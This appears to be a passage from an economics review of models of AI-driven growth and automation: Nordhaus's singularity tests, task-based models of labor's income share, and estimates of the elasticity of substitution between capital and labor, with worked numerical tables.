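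In his model, information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly while labor grows slowly or not at all. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but this alone implies little about the whole economy, because production also needs labor, energy and materials. If information substitutes poorly for these other inputs (ε below one), its share of income shrinks and further improvement eventually becomes irrelevant. If ε is above one, information's share rises towards 100%, and the economy increasingly consists of information capital producing more information capital.

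Nordhaus simulated this with a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth remains unremarkable for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages grow by 200% a year, although nearly all income goes to capital. Wages can rise this fast because, at this elasticity, they grow about four-fifths as fast as output per worker. Despite the name "singularity", growth in this model is double-exponential, not hyperbolic.

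The delay is long because the elasticity is only slightly above one. In the earlier economy with 20% saving and 5% wear, an elasticity of 1.25 would require machines to become 61 times as productive before accumulation alone could sustain growth. With productivity growth of 10% a year, that would take 43 years.

The simulation treats all workers as identical. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which computers are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but imperfect substitutes for skilled ones. Unskilled wages then fall with the price of computers, while skilled wages rise rapidly. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, whose skill at adding long columns of figures lost its commercial value when mechanical calculators arrived. If computers replaced skilled workers instead, those workers would move into unskilled jobs and wages would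 become more equal.

### Tests of the model on US data

The model makes predictions that economists can check before any explosion occurs. The table lists the six tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), though some of the detailed figures come from the 2015 version.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ε is above one | Estimates are close to one and too imprecise to show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
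| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | It has risen by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing part of all capital | From 1990 to 2012, software rose from 0.7% to 1.6%, but information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% | Positive |
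| Productivity is accelerating outside the information industries, which would reveal gains that official figures miss | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated how far away the singularity was, defining the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the share's trend since 2000 continues in a straight line, it will reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital puts the singularity more than a century away.

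The sixth test responds to the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of digital products. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so unmeasured improvements in it should appear as higher productivity in the industries that use it. Consumers' purchases of it came to about 2.5% of GDP. The 2015 version assumes that statisticians understate productivity growth in these products by as much as 10 percentage points a year, and puts the resulting error for the whole economy at 0.025 points. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, ten times as much. An error of that size would matter for judging the productivity slowdown, though it is far too small to conceal growth near 20%.

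The 2015 version contained two other tests, both negative. The price of capital goods relative to wages should have fallen ever faster, but the decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012. Wage growth should have accelerated, but it slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards products whose prices fall quickly. If they do, the growth rate of the whole economy rises towards, but not above, that of its fastest-improving industries. Data on up to 90 categories of spending since 1929 mostly show instead that categories with falling relative prices have tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This Baumol effect has reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

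These results are better evidence that no explosion was under way by 2014 than that one is a century away. In a CES model, capital's share of income rises nonlinearly, at a rate that depends heavily on ε. For the share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of effective capital to labor must increase about 7,800-fold if ε is 1.25, but only 36-fold if ε is 2. AI might also raise ε itself, and past trends cannot show when that would happen.

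An early response, *Failed Singularity Model*, emphasizes that four of the six supply-side predictions in the first version have the wrong sign. This is a reason not to use the model to predict when a singularity will happen, even from the two predictions that came out right. In a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that the tests use a small amount of short-run data and rely on strong assumptions about technological change, but still counted them as evidence against an early singularity.

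### The tests since 2021

Nordhaus (2021) is the journal version of the paper. Trammell and Korinek report that extending his analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. A study of the supply chains for robots and computers also found little sign that machines were beginning to reproduce themselves without much human labor.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a revised set of tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. The researchers dropped the ratio of capital to output because automation could move it in either direction. Automation may first increase the number of machines relative to output, but the ratio should fall later as each machine becomes more productive.

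On July 1, 2026, the tracker's 12 indicators stood as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence of transformation | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software relative to research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy use; capital's share of the full supply chain for electronics, and the highest such share in any industry |

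The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence of transformation. It rates two indicators as strong, but its method compares recent data with a range centered on each indicator's fitted level in 2010, so an indicator can earn a strong rating by continuing an old upward trend. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing such trends, which is consistent with a shift towards capital that began well before today's AI.

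The supply-chain indicators measure self-replication more directly. They measure the share of spending on a product that eventually goes to owners of capital, counting the suppliers, the suppliers' suppliers and so on. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and everything needed to make it, without paid human work. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

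Labor's share of income has kept falling, as Nordhaus's model predicts. It reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, leaving 47.2% for capital. If capital's share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend Nordhaus estimated, it would reach 80% in about 2096, close to his forecast of about 2100. The record low does not show that ε is above one, because automation of additional tasks, greater market power or higher housing income could also raise capital's share.

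The evidence from productivity is weaker. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics notes that information and communication industries produced more with fewer employees in the third quarter of 2025, and infers that AI is contributing substantially to productivity growth. But the tracker showed no break in economy-wide productivity growth by July 2026. One reason may be that generative AI was involved in only 5.7% of US work hours in mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Even if it had doubled output in those hours, total output would have risen by less than 6%.

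### Whether research could accelerate without warning

The tests look for a gradual change in which machines take a growing share of production and growth rises too. Trammell and Korinek point out that an acceleration led by research could look different. If AI first automates AI research, it might within a few years develop machines that can do most other work. Until then, factories and offices would still depend on people, and national statistics would show little change. US spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2% of GDP in 2024, so research that relied on it could expand greatly without much effect on measured output.

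If this is right, flat productivity figures neither rule out a sudden acceleration nor support the prediction of one, so its supporters need other evidence, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up research. The argument also depends on research advancing quickly while the rest of the economy changes little, which is doubtful if research needs experiments, equipment or experience from ordinary production.

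Interest rates could give some warning even in this case. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates before growth accelerated. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier version and as mild evidence by July 2026. Expectations of explosive growth are only one possible explanation for higher rates. In Yango's model, a temporary improvement in AI raises interest rates because firms want to invest more, while longer lives lower them because people save more for retirement.

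## Task-based models and hard-to-automate tasks, 2016 to 2024

Zeira's task-based model combined tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function, so the labor share fell whenever the automated share of tasks, b, rose. Two later models avoided this prediction, which did not fit the postwar record. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo let inventors create new tasks for people, while Aghion and colleagues kept the set of tasks fixed and made the tasks gross complements.

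### How firms divide tasks between people and machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model orders tasks by how productive people are relative to machines, from lowest to highest. Firms assign each task to whichever does it more cheaply. If an hour of machine time costs $90 and an hour of work costs $30, firms use machines only for tasks that machines do more than three times as fast as people. Because the assignment depends on comparative advantage, people can keep some tasks even if machines are faster at all of them.

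The range of tasks that machines do can stop growing either because no machine can do the next task or because a machine can do it but costs more than a worker. In the first case, an invention that makes another task automatable changes production at once. In the second, firms don't use the invention until wages rise or machines get cheaper.

When machines take over a task, workers crowd into the remaining ones, and this displacement effect lowers the wage. Production also gets cheaper, which raises output and with it the demand for the remaining work. This increase in demand, called the productivity effect, pushes the wage up. If tasks combine by Cobb-Douglas, total wages equal (1−b)·Y, so the wage rises only if output grows by a larger percentage than labor's share shrinks. In the table, b rises from 0.50 to 0.55 in two economies whose capital and workforce stay fixed.

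| | 1.25 machines per worker | 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost saving from automating a task | 20% | 99% |
| Change in output | +0.6% | +25% |
| Labor share | 50% to 45% | 50% to 45% |
| Change in the wage | −9% | +13% |

Automation hurts workers most when machines are only slightly cheaper than labor, because displacement is the same in both columns but the productivity gain is almost zero in the first.

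The wage also depends on whether investors add capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the European Union and assume that automating a task initially saves 20%. In their main scenario, wages fall by 9 to 10% if the capital stock is fixed, but rise by 2.8% if firms can rent as much capital as they want at an unchanged price. The first case can represent the short run and the second the long run, though the model does not describe the years in between.

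### New tasks for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo's larger change was to add a second kind of invention, which creates tasks instead of automating them. Each new task replaces the oldest one, so the total number stays the same. People start with an advantage in the new tasks. Suppose machines do 50 of an economy's 100 tasks. In one year machines take over two more, while inventors create two new tasks that replace two old automated ones. Machines still do 50, so b has not changed. Output grows because people are more productive in the new tasks than in the ones they left. This makes the progress labor-augmenting, as the steady-state growth theorem requires.

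*The Race between man and machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) explains why the invention of new tasks for labor should keep pace with automation. Automation tends to raise productivity more than wages. This makes labor cheap relative to what it produces, so tasks that use labor become more profitable to invent. The earlier version, *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), adds that cheaper labor also weakens the incentive to automate further. After a burst of automation, the economy therefore tends to return to steady growth with a stable labor share.

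Labor's overall share of income can stay stable while its distribution among workers changes a lot. When Acemoglu and Restrepo let workers differ in skill, inequality rises during the transition after a burst of either automation or new tasks.

### How complementary tasks reduce to a CES function

Aghion and colleagues set σ, the elasticity between tasks, below one. Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks and labor over the rest, so each automated task uses K/b units of capital and each remaining task uses L/(1−b) units of labor. Output is then

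Y = A·[b·(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)·(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Collecting the powers of b turns this into the CES function of capital and labor:

Y = A·[(A_K·K)^ρ + (A_L·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where A_K = b^((1−ρ)/ρ) and A_L = (1−b)^((1−ρ)/ρ).

The automated share therefore enters through the same two terms as capital-augmenting and labor-augmenting technology. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and both exponents are −2. Effective capital is K/b², effective labor is L/(1−b)², and with A at one the formula becomes

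Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1−b)²/L].

Raising b, the share of tasks that are automated, from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies effective labor by 25 and cuts effective capital by 69%. Automation is therefore labor-augmenting and capital-depleting. With 100 machines and one worker, capital per automated task falls from 200 units to 111, because the same machines cover more tasks. Labor per remaining task rises from 2 units to 10, because the worker has fewer tasks to do.

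Automation also lets firms use capital in more tasks, which by itself has the same effect as adding capital. Whether this outweighs the effect of spreading capital more thinly depends on σ. It does when tasks are substitutes, but not when they are complements, because a shortage in any one task then limits total output. At σ = 2, for instance, effective capital is b·K and effective labor is (1−b)·L, so automation augments capital and depletes labor. Under Cobb-Douglas, automation changes the exponents on capital and labor instead of augmenting or depleting either.

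The next table compares the two forms for K = 100 and L = 1. Wages are in units of output.

| Automated share b | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per automated task, K/b | 200 | 111 | 101 |
| Labor per remaining task, L/(1−b) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Output, σ = 0.5 | 4 | 55 | 101 |
| Output, Cobb-Douglas | 20 | 87 | 101 |
| Labor share, σ = 0.5 | 99% | 55% | 1% |
| Labor share, Cobb-Douglas | 50% | 10% | 1% |
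| Wage, σ = 0.5 | 3.9 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Wage, Cobb-Douglas | 10 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Ceiling on output with unlimited capital, σ = 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

At b = 0.5, output differs fivefold between the two forms. The complementary economy has already reached 99% of its ceiling, so adding machines would raise its output by about 1% at most, while automating more tasks would raise it greatly. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, doubling the machines would still raise output by 41%.

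The disagreement disappears near full automation. At b = 100/101, every task uses 101 units of input, whether people or machines do it. When all tasks run at the same level, none is scarcer than another, so output does not depend on how well one task substitutes for another. Output is K + L, or 101. The worker then earns no more than a machine, because the high wages in the earlier columns came from labor's scarcity in tasks that machines could not do. Aghion and colleagues state that, in general, automation raises output only while K/b exceeds L/(1−b). Past that point, firms would leave any further automatable tasks to people.

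The CES labor share falls from 99% to 1% only because capital is held at 100. If b instead stays at each value long enough for capital to adjust, with 20% saving and 5% wear as before, the capital stock settles at 15, 319 and about 30,000 machines, and output at 3.75, 80 and about 7,550. The labor share is then 94%, 80% and 75%. With σ at 0.5, labor can therefore keep three-quarters of income while machines do 99% of tasks, if capital grows fast enough to keep pace with automation. Under Cobb-Douglas, the labor share is 1−b regardless of the amount of capital.

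### The race between automation and cheaper goods

In the complementary economy, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share is

(b/(1−b))^(1−ρ)·(K/L)^ρ.

At σ = 0.5 this equals (b/(1−b))²·(L/K). Automation raises the ratio, as in Zeira's model, while capital accumulation lowers it, because the prices of automated goods fall faster than the quantities people buy rise. If capital per worker doubles and b stays fixed, the ratio halves. To keep the ratio constant, b/(1−b) would have to rise by 41%, for instance if b rose from 50% to 59%.

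Aghion and colleagues use this to connect automation with the Baumol effect. Farming and manufacturing automated early, their goods became cheap, and their share of spending fell. On this account, these industries became highly automated without most of national income going to capital, because spending moved to services that still needed people. The model does not determine whether automation raises capital's share of income more than the shift in spending lowers it. That depends on how research effort turns into automation. Aghion and colleagues think economists know too little about this, so they try several paths for b.

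### Steady growth from steady automation

In the simplest path, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If the fraction is 1%, machines do half of all tasks after 69 years, 90% after 229 years and 99% after 458 years, but never all of them. Since 1−b shrinks at a constant rate, A_L grows at a constant rate. The depletion of capital fades because A_K approaches one as b does. Progress then becomes purely labor-augmenting, which produces steady growth with constant income shares.

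In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, A_L grows by 2% a year and other technology stays constant. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about one-third, leaving labor with about two-thirds even as it does a shrinking share of the work.

The stable level of the labor share depends strongly on σ. In the long run, growth equals the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year divided by 1−σ, and capital's share equals (K/Y)^ρ. The next table assumes that 1% of remaining tasks are automated each year, 20% of output is saved, and capital depreciates by 5% a year.

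| σ | Long-run growth | Long-run labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3% |

Depending on σ, the same pace of automation thus produces an economy much like today's or one with rapid growth and almost no labor income, even though tasks are gross complements in every row. As σ approaches one, the results approach those of Zeira's model. An elasticity below one is enough for labor to remain a bottleneck, but labor's share of income is large only if the elasticity is well below one.

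### What happens when automation stops

If automation halts at b = 0.9 while general technology improves by g = 1% a year, growth under Cobb-Douglas stays at g/(1−b), or 10%, forever. With σ below one, growth instead falls towards 1%. Capital keeps accumulating in the automated tasks, but their goods get so cheap that their share of spending shrinks towards zero and the labor share rises towards 100%. Overall growth is a spending-weighted average of growth across tasks, so it converges to the growth rate of the tasks that people still do.

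The halt in automation prevents further gains from it, but the earlier gains remain. In the economy with 20% saving and 5% depreciation, increasing the automated share of tasks from 50% to 90% raises long-run output 21-fold.

Steady growth in the previous example required automation to be the only form of progress. Aghion and colleagues consider this too extreme because tractors and computers also improve. They therefore simulate an economy in which general technology improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds at exactly the rate that keeps capital's share constant. Growth then accelerates. With constant shares, output grows at the rate of technological progress plus b times the growth rate of capital, so capital accumulation adds more to growth as b rises. Automation stops after 150 years in the simulation, and the forces just described then pull growth back towards 2% and reduce capital's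 share.

Keeping the shares constant in this way requires automation to slow down at exactly the right rate. The capital share, the growth rate or both tend to rise in this model. Aghion and colleagues get closer to the US record by alternating 30 years of automation with 30 years without any, while general technology improves by 0.4% a year. The result includes a period of slow growth with a high capital share, like recent decades. This is weak evidence for the model, because changing the parameters can produce many other patterns, including a later rise or fall in the capital share.

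### Better machines against more automation

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, offer another way to reconcile improving machines with steady growth. In their framework, machines become more productive at the tasks they already do and also take over additional tasks. When tasks are complements, the first change lowers capital's share of income and the second raises it. If the two offset each other, income shares stay constant and progress is labor-augmenting on balance, even though all the improvements are in machines.

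When σ = 0.5 and each machine becomes q times as productive, effective capital is q·K/b². Raising b from 0.50 to 0.55 reduces effective capital per machine by 17%, so machines have to become 21% more productive to offset it. The same increase in b raises effective labor by 23%. In aggregate data, this looks like technology that makes workers more productive, although the only changes are that machines have improved and are used more widely.

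Aghion and colleagues had noticed this possibility but thought such an exact balance unlikely in practice. The balance also cannot last in the simple formula, because going from b = 0.5 to full automation reduces effective capital per machine only by a factor of four. Machines can therefore become only four times as productive before the offset ends.

The balance is less fragile if machines differ in quality. Suppose firms automate a task as soon as a machine would cut its cost by a given percentage, and the machine then improves at a constant rate. As wages rise, firms find it worthwhile to use machines that need more and more capital. Newly automated tasks absorb a lot of capital, while older machines release it as they improve. If firms also automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the two flows eventually balance on their own. Faster improvement in machines then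 results in a lower but still constant capital share, and steady growth continues.

When σ is below one, only automating more tasks raises maximum output, so the price or speed of computers is a poor predictor of AI's effect on growth.

### One policy question under both forms

Bastani and colleagues directly test how much the choice of functional form matters in an applied model. They ask whether automation would ease pressure on public budgets in EU countries, which tax labor more heavily than capital and pay for services such as health care from taxes. Their model economy has a private and a public sector, each of which combines tasks using a Cobb-Douglas function. The rental price of capital is fixed.

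In the main scenario, machines take over an additional 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. If public services grow with demand, output rises by 12%, but the deficit grows by 0.87% of value added, mostly because income moves from labor to capital. If the quantity of public services stays fixed, the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of value added.

An appendix derives the formulas again with CES in place of Cobb-Douglas. In the table, c is the cost of doing a unit of a task by machine and w is the wage, both relative to the price of private goods. The cost c is below one.

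| | Cobb-Douglas | CES |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share in the private sector | 1−b | 1 − b·c^(1−σ) |
| Labor share in public services | 1−b | (1−b)·w^(1−σ) / [b·c^(1−σ) + (1−b)·w^(1−σ)] |
| Automation raises the wage | Yes | Yes, for every σ |
| Automation raises the relative cost of public services | Yes | Yes, for every σ |
| Automation lowers the private sector's labor share | Yes | Yes, for every σ |
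| Automation lowers the overall labor share if the public sector's share of spending stays the same | Yes | Yes if σ is one or more; not always if σ is below one |

Automation can raise the overall labor share because it raises wages. When tasks are complements, higher wages increase labor's share of costs in public services, where people still do most of the work. The overall labor share rises if this increase outweighs the direct loss of tasks to automation. Bastani and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for ruling out such a rise, and it holds for every EU country. The condition requires one number to exceed another, and Germany meets it by a wide margin, with values of 0.72 and 0.09.

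The formulas also give similar magnitudes. With their EU figures, c is about 0.90. Automating another 5% of private-sector tasks lowers that sector's labor share by 5 percentage points under Cobb-Douglas, 4.8 points at σ = 0.5 and 5.5 points at σ = 2. The functional form matters little because the shock is small and tasks done by machine cost almost as much as tasks done by people. However, the appendix establishes signs only for small changes from the starting point, so it provides little evidence about an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

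The fiscal results also hold the productivity of machines fixed. Better machines don't change labor's share under Cobb-Douglas, but they raise it when σ is below 1. At b = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, halving the cost of machine work would raise the private sector's labor share from 52% to 66%. So if AI makes existing machines much better as well as replacing workers, the Cobb-Douglas version overstates the loss of labor income whenever tasks are complements.

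### Whether new tasks can protect labor indefinitely

The fiscal model has no separate mechanism for new tasks. Bastani and colleagues interpret a rise in b as the tasks machines take over minus any new ones people gain, and note that enough new tasks could keep the labor share from falling. The argument for expecting this relies on Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which cheap labor creates an incentive to invent technologies that use it. The stable labor share of the postwar decades fits that account.

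Acemoglu and Restrepo write that there is "no guarantee" that the incentive is strong enough. In their 2016 paper, it is too weak if the long-run cost of renting capital is low enough relative to the wage, and machines end up doing every task.

How fast machines learn new tasks matters as much as how fast people invent them. In the economy with 100 tasks, people do 50 and lose two each year, so a new task stays with people for 25 years. If AI cut that period to five years and inventors still created two tasks a year, people would be left with 10 tasks. Keeping all 50 would require 10 new tasks a year. If machines could do a new task the day someone invented it, inventing tasks faster would not help.

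Trammell and Korinek doubt that any policy to steer technology could permanently keep both growth and the labor share above zero, because rising wages would eventually trigger the switch to robots, as in their model inspired by Hanson's. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model avoids this outcome by assuming that people are more productive in each new task than in the last, while machines are not. Wages rise, but the labor cost of the newest task does not, so machines never become cheaper than people at the newest tasks. This assumption is plausible for specialized equipment, which does not learn new work by itself, but much less so for a robot or an AI system that can do whatever a person can, because such a machine would also be more productive in each new task.

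Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that people will remain in demand both to oversee AI and in work where customers value a human provider, such as childcare, sports, the arts and religious services. They point out that total real spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, although motor vehicles and motorboats took over most of their uses long ago.

That comparison supports the view that people could keep earning something, but it does not show that their share of income would stay constant. People still bought horses even as horses' share of transport collapsed. As with Ray and Mookherjee's protected goods, labor's share would hold steady only if customers kept spending a constant fraction of their income on human services. Inventing new tasks can delay the decline for as long as people learn them sooner than machines do. Labor's share would be permanently protected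 only if there were tasks that machines never master or that customers will not accept from a machine.

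## Estimates of the elasticity and what they measure

Economists have published thousands of estimates of ε, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. They have published far fewer of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because official statistics record wages, hours and machines but not how much of each task the economy performs. Economists need σ to model automation, so they usually infer it from estimates of ε.

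### Four quantities with one name

| Elasticity of substitution between | What people can change when prices change |
|---|---|
| Capital and labor, with a fixed set of automated tasks | How much of each task firms use |
| Capital and labor, when automation can respond (ε) | How much of each task firms use, and which tasks machines do |
| Tasks (σ) | How much of each task firms use |
| Goods | Which products customers buy |

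When the set of automated tasks is fixed, the elasticity between capital and labor equals σ, as in the earlier task-based models.

The elasticity of substitution between goods measures how readily customers switch from one good to another when relative prices change. Nordhaus's data on consumer spending concern this elasticity, so they do not measure how well one step in making a product can replace another.

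### Why ε is an upper bound on σ

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models firms that use a machine for a task whenever it is cheaper than a person. When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, firms use somewhat more of the tasks that machines do. They also switch to machines for tasks that machines could already do but that people did slightly more cheaply.

Suppose machines do 50 of 100 tasks, each task accounts for 1% of costs, and σ is 0.3. Suppose also that wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital. If machines keep the same 50 tasks, capital per worker rises by about 3%. If firms also automate one more task, capital per worker rises by about 7%. An economist who compared that rise with the change in wages would estimate ε at about 0.7. With two more automated tasks, the estimate would be above 1.1.

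Higher wages can move tasks from people to machines but not the reverse, so ε is at least as large as σ. An estimate of ε below one therefore implies that tasks are complements, but an estimate above one is consistent with tasks being either complements or substitutes.

This reasoning assumes that either a person or a machine does each task alone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people often use AI as a partner in a task, so better machines might make workers more productive in the tasks that limit output. Joint production also weakens the upper bound. If every task needed both inputs, with an elasticity of 0.2 between them, and σ was 0.8, then ε would lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and so below σ, as long as automation did not respond.

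### Wage differences between American towns

Estimating ε is difficult because technology changes along with wages. If capital per worker doubles while wages double relative to the cost of capital, ε could be one, with no change in how effective labor is relative to capital. It could also be 0.5, if technology has made labor twice as effective relative to capital. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products cannot distinguish between these explanations. Economists therefore need differences in wages or capital costs that technology did not cause.

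Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimate the elasticity within a plant from wage differences between local labor markets in the United States. These differences persist for decades, while capital costs roughly the same everywhere because firms can move it around the country. They compare plants in the same industry, mainly using the Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants, and find an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

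High-wage areas might also have more skilled workers or different technology, which would push the estimate towards one. To check this, Oberfield and Raval used only the wage differences that arise from climate and geography or from how well local industries outside manufacturing were doing. Climate and geography affect wages because people accept lower pay in pleasant places. The estimates based on these differences ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

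Plants in high-wage areas have had time to automate more of their work, so these figures include the effect of wages on automation. They exclude the effect of any new inventions that a nationwide rise in wages would encourage. In Oberfield and Raval's model of such inventions, the elasticity moves towards one but does not pass it.

Customers add a further kind of substitution. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on labor have to raise their prices more, and they lose sales to plants that use more capital. The elasticity for an industry is therefore

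(1−χ) × (elasticity within plants) + χ × (response of plants' size to their costs).

χ measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their costs. It is zero if all plants have the same share and one if each plant uses only capital or only labor. In 1987 the average χ was about 0.1, the elasticity within plants was 0.43 and the response of plant size was 2.9, which gives an elasticity of 0.68. For manufacturing as a whole, Oberfield and Raval report an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970. The lower figure for individual plants is a better guide to σ, because the higher figures also include customers switching between suppliers, which is not evidence of how well tasks substitute for one another inside a plant.

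### The average of 121 studies

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of ε from 121 studies. Their simple average is 0.9, close enough to one to make Cobb-Douglas look reasonable, but selective publication accounts for much of that figure. If researchers mainly report positive and statistically significant results, an imprecise study appears only when its estimate happens to be large. Imprecise studies then find a higher elasticity on average than precise ones, whereas the averages would match if researchers reported every result.

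Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues also give more weight to better methods, which lowers it further to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. Two choices are enough to produce this lower figure: comparing industries instead of countries, and using information about how firms choose capital as well as labor. Readers who reject either choice have less reason to accept 0.3, but the 0.5 figure depends on neither.

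The average combines studies of firms, industries and whole countries over different periods. The length of the period matters because automation takes time. Oberfield and Raval followed individual plants over the years and found an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. An average that includes many short-run estimates may therefore be too low for a forecast covering several decades.

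### More recent estimates

In *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, Young (2025) finds that the productivities of capital and labor trade off against each other. Jones and Tonetti put Young's estimates of ε at around 0.4 to 0.5. They find a similar pattern in US private business between 1950 and 2023, when labor-augmenting technology improved by 2.3% a year and capital-augmenting technology declined by 1.0% a year. With stable income shares, the decline means only that capital grew about 1% a year faster than output.

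The 70-year decline in the measured productivity of capital is unlikely to mean that machines got worse. Automation causes such a decline when σ is below one and a rise when σ is above one. The decline is therefore some evidence that tasks are complements, and this evidence does not depend on an estimate of ε. It is not conclusive, because statisticians adjust the quantity of capital for quality, and if they overstate the improvement in new machines, capital will also look less productive.

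Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report higher estimates. They fit a CES function to output per hour and estimate ε at 0.92 for the United States between 1954 and 2019, with a standard error of 0.017. For eleven other rich countries combined, the estimate is 0.72, but its standard error of 0.196 is too large to rule out a value of one. Their method assumes that general technology helps capital and labor equally, and it uses an approximation that is accurate only when ε is near one. For both reasons, the estimate for the United States is less certain than its small standard error suggests.

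### Estimates above one

In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated ε at 1.25 from differences between countries in the price of capital goods. Thomas Piketty's estimates, published the same year, ranged from 1.3 to 1.6. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed the fall in the labor share to cheaper capital goods, and Piketty attributed it to the accumulation of wealth. Both explanations require ε to be above one, because otherwise more capital would not lower the labor share.

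Gechert and colleagues find that comparisons between countries tend to produce higher estimates than comparisons between industries. They also cite work by Andrew Glover and Jacob Short that attributes Karabarbounis and Neiman's high figure to estimation biases.

Oberfield and Raval argue that wages and capital costs cannot explain why the labor share in US manufacturing fell faster after 2000. The share fell from about 73% in 1970 to 55% in 2011, and more than half of that decline came after 2000, but the contribution of wages and capital costs hardly varied over the period. They attribute the decline to a shift in firms' demand from labor to capital, which could reflect offshoring as well as automation.

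The dispute continues. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* finds in European data that information technology and intellectual property capital together are gross substitutes for labor, while traditional capital is a complement. A 2025 version of the study attributes almost all of the fall in the labor share to information technology and intellectual property capital. It also calculates an overall ε above one, which rose until 2008 and then declined.

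If these higher estimates are right, capital accumulation can reduce the labor share. But tasks could still be complements. In the earlier example, automating two extra tasks produced an estimate above 1.1 even though σ was 0.3.

### The income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti offer a second argument for complementarity. The share of US private business income going to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously over the same years. Prices therefore fell faster than purchases grew, as happens when the elasticity is below one.

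The direction of the change supports this reading, but its size does not support an elasticity as low as 0.3. If computing power grew 1,000-fold relative to other inputs after the peak, and firms used computers for the same tasks throughout, a fall in the share from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply an elasticity of about 0.95. Under the same assumptions, an elasticity of 0.5 would have reduced the share to below 0.005%.

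However, the tasks firms used computers for changed over the period. New uses raise computers' share, so the data could also fit a much lower elasticity, meaning stronger complementarity, if those uses grew fast enough. Inferring the elasticity from the share in the late 1990s alone would even suggest that computers were substitutes for other inputs, because their share rose while computing power was growing quickly.

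Estimates also depend on how information technology is defined. In Nordhaus's data, software's share of capital rose while computer equipment's share fell. Jerbashian finds substitution in a category that also includes intellectual property.

Predictions differ greatly depending on whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.95. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of unlimited software, which would raise US output by only 2% because software accounts for 2% of GDP. That figure is exact if the elasticity between software and everything else is 0.5. The gain would be 0.9% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 47% at 0.95.

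### Substitution in an economy of inflexible firms

An economy can substitute capital for labor even if none of its firms can. Suppose one firm needs three workers and one machine for each unit of output, and another needs one worker and three machines. If both produce the same amount, the economy has one machine per worker. If higher wages then reduce the first firm's share of output to a quarter, the economy has 1.67 machines per worker, although neither firm has changed its methods.

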